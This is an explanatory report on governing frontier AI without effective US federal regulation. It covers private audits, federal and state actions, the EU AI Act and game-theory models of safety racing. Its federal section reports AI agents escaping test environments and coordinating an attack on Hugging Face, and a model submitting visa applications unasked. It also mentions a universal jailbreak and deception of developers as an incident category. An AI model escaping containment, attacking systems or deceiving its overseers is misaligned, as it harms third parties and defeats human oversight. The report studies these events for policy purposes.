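# AI governance without effective federal action: private and third-party alternatives

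## What would it mean to govern AI without effective government action?

AI governance is the set of rules, checks and sanctions that shape how organisations build, release and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. For other products that can do serious harm, Americans expect a federal agency to do much of this work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may go on sale, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Frontier AI has no such agency. At the start of December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Voters had just elected Democratic majorities in both chambers of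 Congress, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what they would do about AI.

Private governance means rules, checks and sanctions set or run by bodies other than a government. It includes public promises by companies, agreements among rivals, outside auditors and insurers. Some advocates see it as a stopgap until Congress acts, and others would prefer it anyway. In both cases, it has to do work that a regulator would otherwise do.

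### The work a regulator does

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) defines governing as setting rules, enforcing them, resolving disputes about them and holding violators to account. Governing can also be divided slightly differently, into five tasks: setting standards, obtaining information, deciding what is allowed, enforcing the decision, and compensating or correcting harm. Obtaining information is a separate task here because frontier developers hold most of the information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the companies largely control what gets tested, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns of the results.

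Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Someone has to decide how much hacking ability is too much for a public release, and which safeguards would make a release acceptable. Someone has to assess the model by running evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), trying to break the safeguards, and looking at how staff already use it inside the company. Someone then has to decide whether to release it to everyone, release it to a few vetted customers, or hold it back. If the decision is to hold it back and a rival is about to launch, someone must be able to enforce that decision. And if the model is released and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, someone has to compensate the hospital, fix or withdraw the model, and revise the standard under which it was released.

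The developer now mostly handles everything on that list up to the moment of harm. It writes a safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. It runs the evaluations, sometimes with invited outsiders, and its executives make the decision and are responsible for keeping to it. Only the hospital's claim is clearly for someone else, a court, to decide. In April 2025, before several states passed AI laws, Ball called tort liability (the law under which injured people sue those who harmed them) the default American mechanism for governing frontier AI development.

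Different bodies can do different tasks. When a company wants to sell a new medicine, it runs the clinical trials and pays a fee towards the FDA's review, while the agency decides whether the product is safe enough. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar split for AI, in which lawmakers say which risks need checking, independent assessors check them, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers act on the findings, which are "evidence, not verdicts". A private substitute can therefore be good at one task and useless at another. An auditor, for example, may prove that a model is dangerous but have no way to stop its release.

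### Five ways for government to fall short

The simplest way for government to fail is to pass no law. Private parties must then set standards, gather information, make decisions and enforce them, or nobody will. Courts are a partial exception, because they will still hear claims from people who have been harmed. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and it helps only a victim who can identify the responsible party and prove the case.

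More often, the law has come late. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recall that American drug makers needed no approval before sale until a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that aviation standards rose sharply after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. Until a law arrives, the same tasks go undone as if there were no law at all. The damage depends on how fast the product changes, and AI changes quickly. Kalkar and colleagues find that leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. A developer that keeps up the average pace will release about eight models before the requirement begins, and standards drafted for the earlier models may fit the later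 ones badly.

A government can also pass a law in time but lack the staff to enforce it. Standards exist and the agency can punish violations, but it cannot obtain or interpret the information it needs, so it relies on the company's word. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had support from both parties, but he says the bureau has too little money and outdated computer systems. Some governments write rules that leave the checking to companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 relevant provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. The existence of a law is therefore poor evidence that anyone outside the company is checking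 whether it complies.

Capture, in which the regulated companies shape the law, is harder to see from outside. All five tasks may appear to be in hand, since there is a standard, inspectors collect data, and officials decide and impose fines. But the standard suits the companies, so diligent work on the other tasks serves the wrong rule. Ball stresses that this need not involve corruption, because officials who know less than the companies' engineers tend to defer to them. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning that excessive deference and self-certification lead to commercial pressure overriding safety. Ball worries at least as much about capture by lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who could lobby a central AI regulator to hamper a technology that competes with them.

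The last failure can occur only in a federal system. When federal law displaces state law, which is called preemption, a federal rule normally replaces the state one. *Null Preemption* (Nash, 2010) describes cases in which the federal government sets a "zero level" of regulation for itself and also stops the states from filling the gap. Nash's main example is greenhouse gas emissions from cars. The Environmental Protection Agency argued that it had no authority to regulate them, and states could not set their own limits without a federal waiver. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency did have the authority, but the agency then refused the waiver and issued no rule for two more years. Nash counts such delay as a form of null preemption in itself. He argues that null preemption can be justified in the narrow set of cases where a national rule would cost more than it is worth and state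 rules would impose substantial burdens on other states.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 House bill, would put federal duties in place of the state ones it blocks. It would bar new state duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed making the federal duties a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. Industry representatives reply that the goal is a single national standard and that preempting state law is only a means to it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator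 from Utah, objected even to a three-year limit on state action, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

If Congress banned state AI laws without setting federal rules, private governance would be worse off than if Congress passed no law. The ban would leave the same tasks undone, and it could also remove state statutes that some private alternatives depend on. Whether victims could still sue would depend on the ban's wording.

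### Degrees of public authority

Those alternatives differ mainly in how much public authority backs them. Self-regulation has the least. Companies restrain themselves, either individually through their own safety frameworks or together through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, where several developers share safety information.

A third-party audit brings in an outside body to check a company's models, safeguards or conduct against stated claims or standards. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews of whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass such a review easily. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that go further. The auditor would verify the company's claims, such as how much computing power it used, and evaluate its systems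 and practices against external standards, with secure access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found little auditing of this kind. Most assessors had no more access than an ordinary user, and those with more worked under confidential, individually negotiated contracts.

Under delegated oversight, a government authorises the private body and can disqualify it. California adopted a version of this in September 2026 with SB 813. A state agency may designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO) if the auditor shows expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to hire one. Illinois took roughly the opposite approach by requiring developers to undergo an audit by qualified professionals. States can therefore decide separately whether to authorise auditors and whether to require audits.

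Ball's own scheme uses legal protection to induce developers to accept private regulation. A government commission would license several competing private regulators, and developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that met its regulator's standards would gain a safe harbour, so victims could not sue it in tort over its customers' misuse of a model. If the commission found a private regulator negligent and revoked its licence, every company under that regulator would lose the protection at once, which gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient regulator.

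| Task | Self-regulation | Third-party audit | Delegated oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Developer or industry body | Developer or outside standards body | Government, or the authorised body under government review |
| Obtaining information | Developer | Auditor, within the access the developer grants | Authorised body, with whatever access the law secures |
| Deciding what is allowed | Developer | Developer, with the auditor's findings in hand | Developer, unless the law ties release to a certificate |
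| Enforcing the decision | Developer's managers and board | Customers, investors and the press, if the auditor may publish | Loss of the certificate and its benefits; regulators and courts |
| Correcting harm | Courts and settlements | Courts, with the audit as possible evidence | Courts, within the limits of any safe harbour |

### The law underneath private schemes

Nearly all of this depends on the state. An auditor sees a developer's secrets under a contract, which is binding because a court will enforce it. Ball's safe harbour would attract nobody if courts could not award damages, and he says his private regulators would get all their authority from the government commission.

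Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, shows how far private law can hold a company to a promise. Meta placed an initial $130 million in an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years. The trust is a separate legal entity that holds the board members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' agreement. Meta therefore cannot simply take the money back or dismiss a critic. But it can decline to add more money, and Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the board still depends on the company's goodwill.

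In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2010) studied the codes that companies and campaign groups wrote for labour conditions, human rights and the environment where treaties had failed to regulate global business. They sort these schemes on a "Governance Triangle" according to the roles that states, firms and non-governmental organisations play in each. Most of the schemes are voluntary because private bodies have no authority to make binding law. Abbott and Snidal think such schemes can achieve a lot if states and international organisations act as orchestrators, backing the better standards and steering the rest, but they found far too little of that support. Governing AI "without government" therefore usually means governing it without a federal regulator while relying on state legislatures and courts.

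### First choice or second best

Some people would want private governance even if Congress were ready to act. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise, or to match the pace of AI companies. They add that private auditors spread oversight power across many institutions instead of concentrating it in a single public agency. Ball expects that governing AI well will require advanced AI, which agencies are slow to adopt, and he doubts that Congress would properly fund even a popular regulator. He also asks why people who distrust other monopolies accept one in regulation. Competing private regulators could try different methods, and companies could leave one that was slow or wasteful.

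Proponents of the claim about expertise acknowledge that it has limits. Ball concedes that the British and American governments' AI safety institutes have, by most accounts, hired able staff. Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes' pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed.

People who think private governance is always second best object first that it lacks a democratic mandate. They argue that deciding which risks to guard against, and what to give up in doing so, is a political question, and auditors are not elected. In a survey by Fathom, an organisation where Ball held a fellowship, 56 per cent of Americans said they would entrust the development of AI guardrails to independent experts. This is some evidence of public trust, but it does not give those experts authority. Kalkar and colleagues hold that verifiers should have no say over which risks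 warrant regulation.

The other complaint is that private bodies cannot compel companies to cooperate. Kalkar and colleagues say independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies, some of which have reportedly limited assessors' access and set them very short deadlines. A voluntary scheme also cannot bind a company that does not join, and Brundage and colleagues warn that careful developers would then bear costs that careless ones avoid. They favour private auditors, but partly for this reason they reject a purely private system. They want government to set minimum requirements, supervise the auditors and punish negligent audits.

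Much of the dispute depends on what private governance is compared with. It looks weak next to a competent, well-funded agency with power to inspect and forbid, but much better next to the agency that a divided and heavily lobbied Congress might actually create. Ball would settle the question with an experiment in which developers choose between his private regulators and ordinary exposure to lawsuits. This would show which arrangement developers prefer, but a sceptic could fairly object that their preference is a poor measure of how safe the arrangement is for everyone else.

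## What has the US federal government done, and what has it left undone?

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, so federal policy has come mainly from presidents, who can revoke a predecessor's orders in a day. In October 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The order did not give the government power to block a release. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Congress has not replaced the reporting requirement.

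### The attempt to override state law

For most of the next two years, the administration worked harder at limiting state rules than at writing federal ones. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, Trump tried to get a similar result by executive action. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to fight state AI laws in court. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws access to part of a federal broadband fund, Broadband Breakfast reports. In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a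 law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

None of these documents can override a state law by itself. Federal law overrides state law when Congress says so, or when the two conflict and a court finds that the federal rule prevails. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, has raised this objection at each step. The FTC's theory also has a difficulty with frontier safety laws, because there is hardly any federal scheme for them to conflict with.

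Legal pressure can change state law even without a ruling, though. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a law based on notices, which EPIC said removes "many important safety and testing requirements". It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original act. But any state considering a strict AI law now has to allow for the cost of fighting the federal government in court.

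On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a larger unit, the Super Intelligence Task Force, that absorbs the earlier task force's work. "Super intelligence" has been the administration's official term for AI since September. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the unit will coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI. Its founding memorandum is mostly about criminals, foreign states and fraudsters who misuse AI, but it also includes a request for advice on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

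### Testing by consent

The federal body with the most relevant technical skill is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and directed it towards national security. Its staff measure, for example, whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They can test any publicly available model, as they did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, but they need an American developer's agreement to test its model before release. No law lets CAISI demand access, order a repair or delay a launch.

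Britain's AI Security Institute works on the same voluntary basis, and its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 illustrate the difficulty. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts how the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed this with its own tests. It released the model even though the institute had not been able to test the final version properly. The article's author, Shakeel Hashim, objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe, and that OpenAI had no duty to listen to the testers anyway. He does not claim that the model was dangerous. The testing was still useful because it found a serious flaw before the model's release.

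CAISI is also subject to the politics of the Commerce Department, which oversees it. The department reportedly planned to make Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, CAISI's director, but dropped him while he was completing the paperwork. It chose Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, instead.

### Investigations and a task force

The administration's tone changed after the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

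On 30 September the FTC made public an industry-wide investigation covering Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse their incidents. Two weeks later the agency sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026) found no formal action against either company by early November and noted that an investigation is not an accusation.

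These demands are compulsory, which makes them the strongest tool the federal government now uses to get safety information from developers. But the law behind them is poorly suited to the problem. The FTC can act against conduct that deceives consumers or causes them substantial injury they could not reasonably avoid, and a developer that takes reckless risks with an unreleased model may do neither until something goes wrong. The agency also generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It has to obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Still, Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its initial public offering that the investigation could be costly and could force changes to the design of its models.

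Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes its job as coordinating the federal response, and the administration has not presented it as a conventional regulator. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them.

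The Force's first action came within a week. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models, during testing, had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, none of which went any further. The Force told all AI companies to report such incidents immediately and repair the damage, and it called this a national security obligation. But Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, noted that the statement named no means of enforcement and no penalty. Eight days after the announcement, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton, who leads the Force, cited the visa incident as a reason it was considering mandatory reporting. The October statement was therefore probably not a binding rule. Companies may well comply anyway, because few of them want a quarrel with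 the White House.

### The case for restraint

The administration's main argument for holding back is that excessive regulation could weaken American companies in their competition with China. Clayton, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*, said, "The risk of not being first is high." He has also said that the government should stay informed about each advance without preventing it. On this view, the law already assigns responsibility. Clayton says a company is answerable if its product hacks a website, and, citing the companies' logs, Ferguson says the systems followed their instructions rather than acting on their own. If that is right, ordinary law enforcement may be enough, and a new licensing system would slow every developer to prevent harms that courts can already punish.

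Opponents of state laws object to their cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that conflicting rules burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. Keith reports that Schruers gave the example of online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

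Critics reply that the administration has offered very little in place of the state rules it attacks. EPIC called the March framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, disputed the premise about China at a Senate hearing, saying that if the two countries race, the AI will win. The China argument carries weight against rules that would delay American models by months, but much less against a duty to report incidents, which takes a developer little time. The Force's own October statement suggests that the administration partly agrees.

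### A divided government

On 3 November 2026 voters gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The poll is therefore better evidence of general anger about AI than of demand for any particular rule on frontier models.

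Members will have many AI proposals to consider when the new Congress meets in January. The FRONTIER Act would, among other things, let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain disasters. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking.

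But Trump can veto any of these until January 2029. If every member voted, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Even ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes. Crowell & Moring sees openings for legislation where the parties agree but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

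The speakers on the December panel wanted different things but made similar forecasts. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive, and Butler did not expect the president to sign a bill within a year. Three people are a small sample, but their agreement carries some weight because each has a reason to promote Congress or the states. Although Fiefia defends state law, he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

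Congress can still obtain information without the president's signature. Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and Democrats plan to ask how AI companies disclosed their safety incidents. They have not decided who will lead the questioning. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker of the House, declined to rule out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdiction.

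The election may matter sooner in the states. Democrats took six more governorships, for a total of 30, and gained full control of government in six more states. They also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and attorneys general can bring cases under existing laws.

### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the main American law on frontier safety now in force. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks it sees in its internal use of its models. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Employees who report dangers can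 sue if the company retaliates. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, but an analysis by the California State Assembly says that the bill prescribes no particular standards.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the reporting rule. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

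- access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls

The attack injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe, which the act defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, which covers deception, comes closest, but the act counts deception only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the act, according to The Next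 Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its testing created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has tested either account yet. If Bonta's is right, a state with subpoena power tried for months and could not get a full list of incidents from one company.

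New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text dropped that ban.

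The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in sales, 3 per cent is $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

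Americans benefit somewhat, because a developer that tests a model or repairs a safeguard for Europe will often use the same work at home. But a recall in Europe would leave the model on sale in the United States. The Act also centres on models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission has less power over systems a developer uses only internally. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

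The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| Task | What binding law does now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | California makes large developers write and follow their own safety frameworks. The EU requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. | A US law that says how safe a frontier model must be |
| Obtaining information | California requires reports and incident notices, and New York will from January 2027. The FTC and state attorneys general can issue subpoenas. The European Commission can demand documents and test models. | A US right to test models before release; a duty to report escapes that injure nobody; outside audits, which Illinois will require from 2028 |
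| Deciding what is allowed | The Commission can restrict or recall a model in the EU. | Any US body whose approval a developer needs before release or risky internal use |
| Enforcing the decision | California can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The FTC can seek orders against unfair or deceptive conduct. | Federal penalties for unsafe frontier development; a clear US power to halt a dangerous model quickly |
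| Correcting harm | Injured people can sue under ordinary tort law, and state attorneys general can seek court orders. | A federal liability rule for AI agents; any guarantee that a developer can pay for a very large loss |

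## Why do AI companies struggle to cooperate on safety without a regulator?

Without a US regulator to approve their releases, frontier developers set their own pace, and many of their employees think no company can slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

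These statements are evidence of what insiders believe, but a company that wants to move fast anyway can always blame its rivals. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that excuse would be valid.

### One choice between care and speed

Suppose two developers are each building a new model and must choose between care and speed. Care means finishing the safety tests and fixing the problems they reveal, even if that delays the launch. The numbers below show how much a developer values each outcome, counting both profit and risk.

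| | Rival chooses care | Rival chooses speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer chooses care** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer chooses speed** | 4 | 1 |

If the rival is careful, speed earns the developer 4 instead of 3, because it reaches customers first. If the rival is fast, speed earns 1 instead of 0. Speed is better by 1 in both cases, so the developer does not need to guess what the rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful does not help, because breaking it still gains 1. A regulator could solve the problem by fining fast developers more than 1.

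The decline in safety would probably be gradual. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe a developer that trims its safety spending to get ahead, which gives its rivals a reason to trim theirs. This could continue until winning is barely worth it for the winner. Drug companies also gain from being early, and the paper's most plausible explanation for why they do not all do the same is that regulation, liability and customers already make them pay for much of the harm that unsafe products cause.

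### Playing again

Developers compete over one model after another, so a company that chooses speed over care today can suffer for it later. Suppose each developer starts out careful and stays careful until it sees its rival choose speed, after which it always chooses speed too.

Whether this threat works depends on how much the developers value future payoffs. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures this. A payoff is worth d times as much if it comes one round later, and d² times as much if it comes two rounds later. A low d can mean that a company is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

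Suppose first that the rival sees the cheating after one round. The cheat gains 1 at once, because it gets 4 instead of 3. From the next round on, both developers are fast, so it gets 1 instead of 3 and loses 2 every time. The discounted sum of those losses is 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on, which equals 2d/(1 − d). Care holds if the losses are at least as large as the gain:

2d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, so 2d ≥ 1 − d, and d ≥ 1/3.

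If the rival needs two rounds to notice, the cheat gains 1 in the first round and another 1, worth d today, in the second. The losses start only in the third round:

2d²/(1 − d) ≥ 1 + d, so 2d² ≥ 1 − d², and d ≥ 0.58.

A developer with a d of 0.5 would therefore keep its promise if its rival could detect cheating after one round, but break it if detection took two. Slower detection gives the cheater more rounds of gain and delays the punishment, which makes it count for less. With a delay of four rounds, d would have to be at least 0.76 for the developer to keep its promise. Faster detection makes an agreement easier to keep even if the penalty stays the same.

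A rival's progress is hard to detect in AI because companies can use a model internally before anyone outside knows about it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes this problem using two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can sustain a safe pace without government if that risk is high enough, but not if it is low. At intermediate risk, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

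Fudenberg and Koh then consider the case where each firm sees its rival's new model only when it is deployed. At intermediate risk, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before deployment is below a certain limit, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know how large the risk is, but real developers disagree about it. A developer that thinks the risk is low may race when its more worried rival would gladly slow down.

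Permanent retaliation is also a crude punishment, because all developers become careless in response to one, and the public bears some of the harm. It is dangerous when evidence is unclear. Askell and colleagues note that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival has kept a vague promise, and that some forgiveness can stop a misunderstanding from destroying trust.

### Leads that cannot be recovered

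Impatience is a smaller obstacle to cooperation than the chance that the game will not continue on the same terms after a company cheats. If a round is the time between a leading developer's releases, about two months, ordinary interest rates put d well above 0.9. On these numbers, a company would have to be very impatient to cheat.

The threat works because the cheat's payoff falls to 1 once its rival responds. But suppose one round of speed creates a lasting lead, which earns the cheat L in every later round whatever the rival does. The cheat still gains 1 at first, but it now loses 3 − L in each later round. The condition for care becomes (3 − L)d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, or d ≥ 1/(4 − L) when L is below 3. This threshold is the original 1/3 if L is 1, and it rises to 1/2 if L is 2. Once L reaches 3, the cheat earns at least as much in later rounds as it would have by staying careful, even if the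 rival speeds up too, so no amount of patience will keep it careful.

A careful developer that believes such leads are possible may also fear that waiting would end its only chance to compete. It then has a reason to move first, even if it would much prefer that nobody did. AI might produce such leads if the best models could speed up research on their successors. Askell and colleagues suggest that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single round than a repeated game.

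Nobody knows whether a lead would last. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many industries they have overtaken the leader. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of a race to AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) could completely dominate the losers. They conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, including that of powerful countries. If they are right, persuading developers of this would help a great deal, because a company that expects a permanent lead has the same reason to cheat even if it is wrong.

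### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the extreme case, a single race that ends when one team builds a very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

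A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, the chance of disaster is ε higher. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. Safety therefore tends to fall as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows.

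Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

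Extra information usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that discovers a rival close behind. But when skill matters little (low µ) and enmity is also low, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if capabilities are private and skill matters a lot. With µ at 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

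In the repeated game, developers benefit from seeing more because they learn whether a rival has kept its promise and can punish it later if it hasn't. Information does harm in the race because teams learn how capable their rivals are, with no later round in which to punish anyone. An agreement should therefore try to reveal safety work without revealing who is ahead. This is difficult because a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack provides evidence of both.

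The model is too simple to give real probabilities, because its teams choose a safety level only once and all agree about how safety affects the risk. It is more useful for showing which changes would help, such as mergers between teams or less hostility between them.

### What makes cooperation likelier

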